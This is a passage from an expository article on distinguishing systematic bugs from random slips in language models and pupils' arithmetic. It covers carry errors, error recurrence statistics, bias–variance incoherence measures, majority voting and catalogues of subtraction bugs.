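The noisy detector explains part of Mistral's results better. If Mistral estimated $\Phi$ with the noise that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B (a standard deviation of 0.05), it would get about 76% of sums like 256 + 142 right and 68% of sums like 246 + 155. It actually got 71% and 77% right. But such a detector should also fail occasionally when the tens digits add up to 8 or 10, so we would expect a few such failures among the 200 sums like 236 + 125 and 252 + 163, and Mistral made none. Mistral may combine a limited lookahead with noise, using the tens digits when they determine the carry and an unreliable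 estimate of the units when they don't.

Neither explanation applies directly to the long sums in Bie and colleagues' tests. About 53% of close carries come from digits that add up to 9 on their own. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed would get half of these wrong, or 26% of all close carries, and would solve only about 1% of sums with 15 close carries. GPT-5 did far better on long sums. It may look further ahead, or it may work through the columns in hidden reasoning before it answers, so that it doesn't need to anticipate carries.

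### Which sums would tell them apart

Bie and colleagues treat all columns that add up to 9 or 10 the same way. The two explanations make different predictions if we also look at the digits further right. In each sum below, the tens column counts as a close carry. The noisy detector has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Sum | Tens digits alone | $\Phi$ for the hundreds | Noisy detector, wrong | One column ahead, wrong |
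|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 154 + 255 = 409 | 10 | 1.09 | 4% | 0% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 9 | 1.08 | 5% | 50% |
| 145 + 254 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |

The clearest comparison is between 150 + 250 and 149 + 259. The tens column adds up to 10 in both, including any carry from the units. The noisy detector should make many more errors on 150 + 250 than on 149 + 259, because $\Phi$ is exactly at the threshold for 150 + 250. The lookahead rule always gets 150 + 250 right but has to guess on 149 + 259.

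Longer sums allow a further test. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that can fill in an answer's digits in different orders, sorts 32-digit sums by their longest run of columns whose digits add up to 9. A carry from the right passes through the whole run. A rule that looks one column ahead errs equally often before one 9 or several, while a rule that looks two columns ahead errs only before two or more in a row. With a noisy detector, the error rate should rise from about a quarter before a single 9 to nearly a half before two, because more 9s bring $\Phi$ closer to the threshold.

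Repeating the same sums, as in the test that separated adder A from adder B, would show whether a model fails at different close carries each time or always at the same ones. Bie and colleagues collected only one answer to each prompt and did not report error rates by the lower digits.

Repeating the same problems is not enough to tell the noisy detector from limited lookahead. Wen and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B at temperature zero, where the noisy detector would make the same error each time, as in adder D. A model that looks one column ahead would also repeat its errors if it had a fixed habit, such as always carrying when in doubt. Swapping the two numbers, or replacing a 4 and a 5 in one column with a 3 and a 6, could separate these cases. Either change leaves every column total the same, so a fixed rule based on the totals should fail again, while an error from prompt-dependent noise might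 disappear.

The digits a model writes after a wrong carry could also show how it is adding. Someone who adds 246 and 155 by columns but loses the carry into the hundreds will write 301 instead of 401. The models in *The Lookahead Limitation* tended to write 391. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a wrong 4 at the start led to 400, where column addition with a mistaken carry would give 498. After a wrong first digit, the later digits seem to keep the answer close to the correct sum, which ordinary column addition would not do.

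### Newer tests

The models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. Newer work has tried to extend the noisy detector beyond sums of three numbers, with mixed results.

In 2026, Wen and colleagues found the same concentration of errors near the threshold when Qwen3-4B added four or five numbers. The estimated noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. This increase fits both explanations, because limited lookahead would also produce errors over a wider range. Each extra number increases the share of undecided cases by 10 percentage points.

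In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested the noisy detector on multiplication in *Close enough?*. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting noise curve had an $R^2$ of −1.74, so a flat line would have fit better. This is only weak evidence against the explanation for addition, because multiplication requires several intermediate results and larger carries. The carry can reach 8 in the units column and 17 in the next, as in 99 × 99, but it never exceeds 2 when adding three numbers.

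When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guessing. If the correct digit was 4, for example, it was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. A carry that is off by 1 would change the digit's parity, so it cannot explain most of these errors. The model may track parity more reliably than the digit itself. This could happen if it represents numbers on dials, and reads a dial that repeats every 2 more accurately than one that repeats every 10.

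The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, it did not extend to the leftmost digits of the longest products. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by 1, as they would be if the model had made a carry error.

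## Whether the same error comes back

When a network gets a problem wrong, you can give it the same problem again. It may succeed, give a different wrong answer, or repeat its first wrong answer. Both kinds of failure count as *recurrence*, but repeating the same wrong answer is usually much better evidence of a bug.

### Hard problems and favourite mistakes

Slips can make a network fail the same problems repeatedly, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a network fails 50 easy problems 5% of the time and 50 hard ones 55% of the time, and that every failure is an independent slip. Its overall failure rate is 30%. But if you repeat only the problems it failed, it fails 51% of them again, because most of them are hard.

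In general, if $p$ is the failure probability of a problem and $\bar p$ is its average over all problems, the chance that a failed problem fails again is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

The first term is the baseline if all problems are equally hard. The second comes from differences in difficulty and adds 21 percentage points in this example, even without a bug.

Difficulty alone rarely makes the *wrong answers* match. If a network adds two ten-digit numbers and miswrites one digit at random, there are 90 possible wrong answers, so two slips on the same sum agree only about 1% of the time. If a share $q_j$ of the slips on a problem leads to wrong answer $j$, two of them agree with probability

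$$\sum_j q_j^2$$

On a question with four options, the chance that two independent slips produce the same wrong answer is 33% if the three wrong options are equally likely, but over 80% if one of them attracts 90% of the slips.

Some slips do have a favourite. If Qwen3-4B has the noisy carry estimate described earlier, nearly all its errors on 163 + 263 + 173 should be 699. If the noise changed on every attempt, the model would fail about 42% of the time and give the same wrong answer almost every time it failed. A bug would produce 699 on every attempt. An observer therefore needs to know how often the network fails each problem as well as how often its wrong answers match. (A repeat also tests only the kinds of randomness that vary between the two attempts, as adder D showed.)

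### Following a spiral

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested whether six models that can read images could follow a spiral line. Each image showed a spiral with eight coloured dots, and the model had to list the dots in order from the start of the line. The turns of the spiral were packed at three densities, with 100 images at each. People got 98.6% of the densest spirals right. GPT-5.4 got 94.7% of the loosest ones right but only 20.3% of the densest. The models often followed the line correctly for a while, then jumped outward to the neighbouring turn and continued from there.

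The researchers ran every image three times and measured how well the runs agreed with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two runs were both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the runs agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

The published values combine all three densities, so some of the agreement comes from dense spirals being harder. The second column below shows the $\kappa$ expected from each model's accuracy at each density if its runs were otherwise independent.

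| Model | $\kappa$ from density alone | Measured $\kappa$ | Same wrong sequence when both runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.64 | 0.96 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.58 | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 0.65 | 56.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 41.7% |

Density accounts for much of the agreement. The rest could still come from slips, since two spirals of the same density may not be equally hard.

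Hong and colleagues rely more on the last column. Eight dots can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so random sequences would almost never match, and they conclude from the matches that the failures are largely systematic. But a model that jumps to the next turn does not produce a random order. If it were equally likely to jump at any of six places, independent jumps would match one time in six. With two such places, they would match half the time. Independent jumps could explain Kimi-K3's 42%, but GLM-4.6V's 74% is hard to explain this way. Still, none of the models repeated its wrong sequence every time, as a model with a simple bug would.

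### A screen reader that repeats its misreadings

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026), a study of software agents, did include a baseline for independent errors. One model reads screenshots of simulated phone apps and lists the icons, text and switches it finds, and a second model uses the list to decide what to tap. The first model sometimes leaves out an element or gets its text or state wrong.

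When the reader, Qwen3-VL-4B, misread an element in one attempt at a task, it misread the same element in another attempt 73.2% of the time. Independent errors at the same rate would have recurred 30.9% of the time. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases, compared with 45.6% for independent errors.

InternVL3-8B, a reader from another family, missed most elements, so even independent errors would have recurred 77.6% of the time. When it misread an element once, it did so again 89.7% of the time, which would look even more systematic without that baseline.

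The 98.9% is weaker evidence than it seems. The reader always chose the most probable token and the simulator draws a repeated screen identically, so the same image should produce the same text whatever caused the error. At a temperature of 0.7, misread elements were still misread again 61.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 29.8%. Random token choice is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, but errors that depend on irrelevant details of the image would also recur.

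Xu and Wang also tried to fix the problem, using about 2,000 screenshots. In one approach, they used the screenshots to measure the reader's error rates, then trained the second model on lists with random errors at the same rates. That model completed 52.0% of tasks from screenshots. In another, they trained the reader on the screenshots and the correct lists, which raised the success rate to 80.9%. The retrained reader also misread fewer elements on screens that were not among the 2,000. This is what one would expect if many of the errors had stable causes that training could correct, and random errors imitated them poorly.

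### Confident errors on multiple-choice questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from three OpenAI models for a course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. They wrote their own prompts, so comparing their results also shows whether an error recurs when the wording changes.

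Ding called a result confidently wrong if at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed and at most 30% were right. For GPT-4.1, 28% of the GPQA questions were confidently wrong for every student who tried them, and 50% were confidently wrong for at least one. On average, only 2.5 students tried each question with a given model and type of prompt, so "every student" often means two or three people. Even so, 50 separate samples rarely produce 80% agreement on a wrong option unless the model gives that option a high probability.

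That preference may have little to do with science. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and ran them again. Across the different orders, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A model that answers "C" 50 times may have a misconception about chemistry or a bias toward the letter C. Either would be a bug, but they have different triggers, and repeating the question in its original order cannot distinguish them.

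The answer key may also be wrong. On one question, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D, although the key gave B. Ding thinks a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong key, so some of the most stable "errors" may be correct answers.

On AIME, often no single wrong number recurred, and many responses had no readable answer. GPQA has three wrong options per question and AIME has 999, so two random wrong answers would match a third of the time on GPQA and about 0.1% of the time on AIME. The results therefore don't show that models have bugs in science and slips in mathematics. A fair comparison would measure agreement on each benchmark against the rate expected by chance.

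### Bias and variance

We can also use repeated answers to divide a system's total error into a consistent part and a variable part. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 1 kg too high on one weighing and 5 kg too high on the next. The average squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The readings are 3 kg too high on average, and the square of this, 9, is the *bias* term. The remaining 4 is the *variance*, the average squared distance of the readings from their own mean. A scale that always read 3 kg too high would have no variance.

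Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to language models. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. For multiple-choice questions, they used

$$\underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\right]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

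Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right answer, and $f$ is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the options on one attempt. $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of these over all attempts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Their main statistic, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that is variance:

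$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. It was 4/13, or 31%, for the first scale and would be 0 for the second.

Bias roughly corresponds to bugs and variance to slips, but there are exceptions. A heuristic ensemble that lacks a rule and always gives the same wrong answer has bias but no bug. Adder D's slips would count as bias if the prompt never changed. For GPQA and MMLU (a broad test of general knowledge), Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the prompt, which should turn some errors like D's into variance.

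They found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took models longer to reason about. The same thing happened when they split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. This suggests that harder questions causing more variable errors may not be the only reason for the pattern. Coding agents showed a similar pattern when they took more actions.

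Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy MMLU questions, but a similar or higher one on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell faster. They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

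### Right eight times out of nine

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues objected in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) that the statistic can give strange results. In the experiments on model size, each multiple-choice answer was a single letter. The calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter $10^{-12}$ rather than zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

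Suppose a model answers a question nine times, giving the right answer A eight times and the wrong answer B once. To find the geometric mean, we average the logarithms, and the natural logarithm of $10^{-12}$ is about −27.6. The average is −27.6/9, or −3.1, for A and −27.6 × 8/9, or −24.6, for B. This difference of 21.5 makes A about two billion times as likely as B under $\bar f$, although the model gave A only eight times as often. The bias is therefore practically zero, and all of the error counts as variance.

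If it gives B eight times and A once, almost all of the weight in $\bar f$ is on the wrong answer, B, and most of the error is bias.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 1 right, 8 with the same wrong answer | 24.6 | 21.5 | 3.1 | 12.5% |

The variance is the same in both rows because both models departed from their usual answer once. But the model that is nearly always right gets the highest possible incoherence score.

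Hägele and colleagues got similar results with a squared-error version, which uses the ordinary mean and has much the same property. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$. The variance share is therefore $p$, the model's accuracy.

This is a flaw if the score is meant to show how erratic a model is, which is what claims about the coherence of larger models seem to need. For that purpose, the first row's 100% is badly misleading. The score is reasonable if you want to know what kind of errors the model makes, because its only error was a departure from its usual answer.

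The problem gets worse when the scores are combined over many questions. Graham and colleagues show that the overall share is then roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Imagine that two models answer ten questions ten times each:

- The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right eight times out of ten on the other five. It has 60 wrong answers, of which 10 differ from its usual answer, so its variance share is 17%.
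- The large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question, is right nine times out of ten on five, and is always right on four. It has 15 wrong answers, of which 5 differ from its usual answer, so its share is 33%.

The large model changes its answer half as often as the smaller one, but its incoherence score is twice as high because it makes far fewer consistent errors.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions. It weakens the finding about reasoning length less, because models are less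 accurate on questions that need long reasoning, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the variance share.

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* had raised a related objection earlier. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent despite making hardly any errors. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would be better to have, and defended simple definitions that researchers can measure. Another comment, apparently also from an author, conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Both comments came before the October critique, and no reply to its point about the most common answer had been found by early December 2026.

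### Voting as a test

Voting, usually used to improve answers, can also help diagnose errors. You ask a network the same question many times, take the most common answer, and see which errors remain.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and each attempt is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A majority of 11 attempts is wrong if at least six are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{11-k}\approx 0.078$$

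So voting reduces the error rate from 30% to about 8%. If the wrong attempts gave several different answers, the rate would fall further. Voting doesn't correct a bug, because the bug's wrong answer gets the most votes every time.

| Chance that one attempt is wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 100% (a bug) | 100% | 100% |

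The third row shows the limit of the test. Voting only reveals whether the right answer is the network's most common one, so a slip that happens on 60% of attempts and always gives the same wrong answer persists almost as reliably as a bug. Telling a bug from a very frequent slip also requires counting the votes for the right answer. It gets about 40 of 101 votes with a 60% slip and none with a bug.

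The test is most useful over many problems. A network might fail 30% of them on the first attempt. If every problem has a 30% chance of failure, voting should remove almost all the errors, but if the network has a bug that affects 30% of the problems, the error rate will stay at 30%. Hägele and colleagues similarly averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the theory predicts, and the bias did not change.

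### A million votes in a row

The largest experiment of this kind is the million-move Tower of Hanoi that Meyerson and colleagues solved with GPT-4.1 mini, where an answer needed a lead of three votes. If a single vote is wrong with probability $e$ and all the wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins a race to be $k$ votes ahead with probability

$$\frac{e^k}{e^k+(1-e)^k}$$

The model's short answers were wrong about 0.1% of the time. With $k=3$, a wrong move would win the vote about once in a billion steps, so the whole task would have a 99.9% chance of success. With an error rate of 1%, that chance would fall to 34%. Without voting, even an error rate of 0.1% would leave practically no chance of success.

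These figures assume that all steps are equally hard. A single step at which 60% of votes went to the same wrong move would have ruined the run 77% of the time, and a true bug would have ruined it every time. The run's success is therefore good evidence that none of the million positions triggered a bug in GPT-4.1 mini with this prompt.

Meyerson and colleagues also tested directly for recurrence. Before the main run, they had the model do the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. If the model made about ten errors in each run, bugs would have produced about ten repeats, while independent slips would have produced one repeat in about a hundred such experiments. The result rules out bugs as the cause of most of the errors. But with only about ten errors to check, the test could easily have missed a weaker tendency to recur. If each error had a 20% chance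 of coming back, the chance of seeing no repeats would still be 11%.

The main run was large enough to show such a tendency. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when the researchers allowed very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number. So the errors were not fully independent, though differences in difficulty between steps would be enough to explain this.

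Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg and put it on disk 13. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model treated 14 as the top disk because it came first in the list, and moved disk 13 onto it, although it had read the first peg's list in the correct direction. The two answers recorded the new position differently, so they counted as separate candidates, which may have helped the right answer win. Extra votes taken afterwards increased its lead. The model read the third peg's list correctly more often than not, even though the repeated misreading looks like a bug.

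### When the votes agree on the wrong answer

*LEAD* describes a puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty square between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The researchers asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position.

o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting until one answer was three votes ahead gave a 76% success rate with 11 pieces of each colour and 16% with 12. More votes would not have helped, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

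The model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra piece to long rows of blue pieces. The hard steps also mostly differed between models, so the puzzle alone did not determine which steps were hard.

These errors depend on where the model begins, though one might well call them bugs because they recur, repeat the same wrong answer and have a recognisable trigger. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when its answer started there, but every time when it started two steps earlier and worked forward. Repeating the original prompt any number of times could not have revealed this. The researchers' method therefore combines votes from answers that begin at different steps, and it raised o4-mini's success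 rate with 12 pieces of each colour from 16% to 56%.

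## Whether a rule reproduces the wrong answers

When an error recurs, a faulty procedure may be causing it, but repeating the problem doesn't show what that procedure is. To find out, you can write down a candidate procedure, apply it to the same problems, and check whether it gives exactly the same wrong answers as the system. Researchers first used this test on schoolchildren's subtraction.

### Two ways to borrow from a zero

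Suppose a pupil answers 705 − 9 with 796 instead of 696. He seems to have turned the zero into a 9 without taking 1 from the digit to its left, like the pupil who got 179 for 207 − 128.

*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) describes the reverse bug, in which the pupil takes 1 from the digit beyond the zero but leaves the zero unchanged, which gives 606 for 705 − 9.

| Problem | Right answer | Zero becomes 9, next digit unchanged | Zero unchanged, next digit reduced |
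|---|---|---|---|
| 705 − 9 | 696 | 796 | 606 |
| 306 − 138 | 168 | 268 | 78 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 288 | 98 |
| 315 − 117 | 198 | 198 | 198 |

Both bugs cause errors on exactly the problems that require borrowing from a zero. A teacher who only marked answers right or wrong would see the same pattern from both pupils and might conclude that neither had mastered borrowing across zero. To tell the pupils apart, the teacher would have to look at the digits of their wrong answers.

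One match is weak evidence, because a pupil who knows the whole method but once forgets to reduce the 7 will also write 796. But if he forgets one time in ten, he will forget on five such problems in a row only once in 100,000 tests.

### BUGGY and Debuggy

Trying out faulty procedures by hand is slow, so the group at Bolt Beranek and Newman had a computer do it. Their program BUGGY, described in a 1977 report by Brown and colleagues, is partly a teaching game. It produces pupils' faulty methods by making small changes to a model of the correct one. In 1978 Brown and Burton reported on a much larger data set of about 20,000 test items from 1,300 students.

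Burton then wrote Debuggy, which automated the diagnosis. According to VanLehn, the analysis of thousands of pupils' work turned up 76 different subtraction bugs. Similar studies by other researchers found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

A pupil can have several bugs at once. In an eight-problem test that VanLehn prints, one pupil answers 78 to 306 − 138, 1087 to 3005 − 28 and 4873 to 7002 − 239. Leaving the zero unchanged while reducing the next digit produces all three answers. But the pupil also answers 24 to 34 − 14 and 244 to 251 − 47, and neither problem contains a zero. VanLehn attributes these answers to another bug, in which the pupil writes the repeated digit instead of 0 when the two digits in a column are equal.

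### Allowing for slips

Brown and VanLehn require a bug to account for a whole test. This protects against chance matches, but it can miss the bug of a pupil who also slips. A pupil who slips on 5% of problems will slip at least once on a 20-problem test 64% of the time, and then no bug will match the whole test, even if the pupil has one.

A diagnosis therefore needs some estimate of how far a pupil's answers should stray from those of the faulty rule. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, in *Bug Distribution and Statistical Pattern Classification*, supplied one. Their *bug distribution* gives the probability of each number of slips away from the rule. If a pupil who follows the rule departs from it on problem $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the other problems, the probability of exactly $s$ departures is

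$$P(S=s)=\sum_{|A|=s}\;\prod_{j\in A}p_j\prod_{j\notin A}(1-p_j)$$

Here $A$ runs over every set of $s$ problems on which the departures could occur. The expected number of departures is the sum of the $p_j$. With ten problems and a 5% chance of a slip on each, the pupil makes no slips 60% of the time, one slip 32% of the time, and two or more 9% of the time.

The same approach can compare explanations. For example, five of the ten problems might require borrowing from a zero, and a pupil might get four of those five wrong and everything else right. If he has the bug, he departed from it only once, on the borrowing problem he got right, whereas if he has the correct method, he slipped four times. With a 5% chance of a slip on each problem under either explanation, the bug makes this pattern of marks about 6,900 times as probable as the correct method does.

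But borrowing from a zero is hard, and pupils who know how to do it may slip more often on problems that require it. If such a pupil slips on 40% of those problems, the ratio falls from 6,900 to less than 3. The conclusion depends heavily on the $p_j$, which nobody knows in advance.

The calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, as Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka's model does. Looking at the actual answers helps distinguish slips from the bug if slips can produce many different wrong numbers, but not if the usual slip is forgetting to reduce the next digit, because that slip and the bug give the same number.

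### Bugs that change

Even a correct diagnosis may soon be out of date. VanLehn warns that bugs in people appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between. He treats a bug as a notation for systematic errors, not as an explanation of them.

Brown and VanLehn's theory that pupils improvise when they get stuck can account for this, because the same pupil may improvise differently on different occasions. Given 62 − 38, a pupil who cannot borrow might take the smaller digit from the larger on Monday and answer 36, then write a zero in the units column on Tuesday and answer 30. VanLehn later called this switching from one bug to another *bug migration*.

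If you gave this pupil the same problem twice, he would give two different wrong answers, which could easily be mistaken for slips. Unlike random slips, his errors occur only when he has to borrow, and his answers come from a short list. A language model could err in a similar way if it looks one column ahead to find the carry and guesses when that column doesn't determine it. No rule that gives one answer per problem would match all its answers, but a rule that allowed either carry would.

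### Transformers that stop counting

The most thorough use of this test on neural networks concerns a problem from number theory. You start with an odd number, multiply it by 3, add 1 and halve the result. You repeat this until the result is even, then keep halving until it is odd again. From 53 you get 80, then 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. This is one long step of the *Collatz sequence*, which mathematicians study because of a conjecture that it always reaches 1.

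The calculation has two loops. If the first runs $k$ times and the second $k'$ times, the answer for $n$ is

$$\kappa(n)=\frac{\left(\frac32\right)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 53, $k$ is 1 and $k'$ is 4. Both depend on $n$, and finding them is the difficult part.

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 small transformers to give the answer without written working for odd numbers up to a trillion. Each model read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. After about 300 million examples, accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32.

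The right answer is always odd, but 88% of the base-27 model's wrong answers were even. If the model had only been guessing parity, about half of them would have been. When Charton and Narayanan divided the wrong answers by the right ones, about three quarters of the results were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of two, because the model had stopped halving too soon.

It also stopped halving at predictable points. With $k=1$ it never halved more than three times, with $k=2$ never more than twice, and with $k=3$ or $k=4$ only once. For 53, which needs four halvings, the limit of three gives 10 instead of 5. Of the inputs that needed more halvings than the limit, 99% produced this kind of error.

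These limits also predict the model's accuracy. A random odd number has a given pair of loop lengths with probability $1/2^{k+k'}$. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs within the limits gives an accuracy of 71.9%, and the model scored 71.4%. The pairs with $k$ up to 4 and too many halvings have a total probability of 21.9%, and 21.6% of the model's answers were power-of-two errors.

The remaining errors occurred when the first loop was longer than the model had learned to handle. The model then usually answered as if the first loop had the greatest length it had learned and the second loop ran once. For 31, the first loop should run five times and the answer is 121. Stopping after four gives 161, and running the second loop once halves that to 80.5. Because this isn't a whole number, the rule can predict the model's answer only roughly. In base 27, the rule accounted for 92% of the errors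 that were not powers of two, so the two rules together cover about 98% of that model's errors. Across all the models, Charton and Narayanan report that about 90% of errors follow such predictable patterns in their main analysis, but give 97% in their discussion.

The rules work less well for the best models. The base-24 model made only 243 errors in 100,000 answers, nearly all of them on numbers with a long first loop. Most of the wrong answers were within 1% of the right one, with the first and last few digits correct and some wrong digits in the middle. Other good models failed on the same inputs but wrote different numbers. The loop lengths therefore predict which inputs these models get wrong, but no known rule reproduces their wrong answers.

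### Bug or ensemble?

Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models did not learn a general algorithm. In training, the models learned one pair of loop lengths after another, and accuracy jumped each time. By the end they had a collection of formulas, each valid for one class of numbers, which sounds more like a heuristic ensemble than the right procedure with a bug. The base-27 model can look like it has a bug that cuts the loops short, because it does the arithmetic correctly for whatever loop lengths it uses and the faulty procedure gives an answer for every input.

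There is also evidence against that reading. Once a model could recognise a new class, it was accurate on it almost immediately, as if it already had the general formula and needed only the loop lengths. The paper also notes that ordinary computer programs have limits, such as a maximum size for whole numbers, and few people would say they have no algorithm.

The rules that reproduce the wrong answers don't show whether the model runs a capped loop or uses a set of separate formulas up to the same cap, because both would give the same numbers. They also don't show how the model finds the loop lengths, which depend on the last digits of the number in binary. When Charton and Narayanan trained separate models to convert numbers from one base to another, almost all of them failed, so it is still unknown how the odd-base models recognise binary endings.

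Charton had earlier trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and three deterministic rules explained the models' errors. The models grouped pairs of numbers by the common divisors they could recognise and answered with the largest of those divisors. Which divisors they recognised depended on the base in which the numbers were written. A model that recognised 2 and 4 but no multiple of 3 would answer 4 for 24 and 36, whose greatest common divisor is 12.

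### A large enough catalogue matches anything

Given enough faulty procedures, one will fit almost any set of answers. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn call their own catalogue a deliberately ad hoc theory, because they had written it in the most open-ended language they could find. They made a similar complaint about another group, who modelled bugs by editing a set of subtraction rules. An edit that reproduces a bug may reflect only how flexible the rules are.

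VanLehn's eight-problem test shows how easily this can happen. Taken literally, the bug for equal digits should also affect 306 − 138. After two borrowings the pupil has 1 − 1 in the hundreds column, so he should write 1 and get 178, but he wrote 78. If you add that the bug doesn't apply in the leftmost column, the two bugs fit the whole test. That may well be true of the pupil, but anyone free to add such exceptions can make nearly any diagnosis fit.

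The risk of an accidental match grows quickly when bugs can combine. The 76 subtraction bugs make 2,850 pairs and 70,300 sets of three. Suppose each of these hypotheses has a 1 in 20 chance of accidentally giving a pupil's wrong answer to a problem, independently for each problem. The table shows how many hypotheses you would expect to match all of the pupil's errors by accident.

| Wrong answers to match | Single bugs only | Singles and pairs | Singles, pairs and threes |
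|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 146 | 3,661 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 7.3 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 9.2 |
| 4 | Under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.02 |

Three matching errors are good evidence that a pupil has a single bug, but almost no evidence that the pupil has a combination of three bugs. This is a rough estimate because a hypothesis must also reproduce the pupil's right answers, which rules out many chance matches, while real errors cluster on a few likely numbers, which makes chance matches more common. For a network, you could measure the rate of chance matches by shuffling its wrong answers among similar problems and counting how many the rule still matches.

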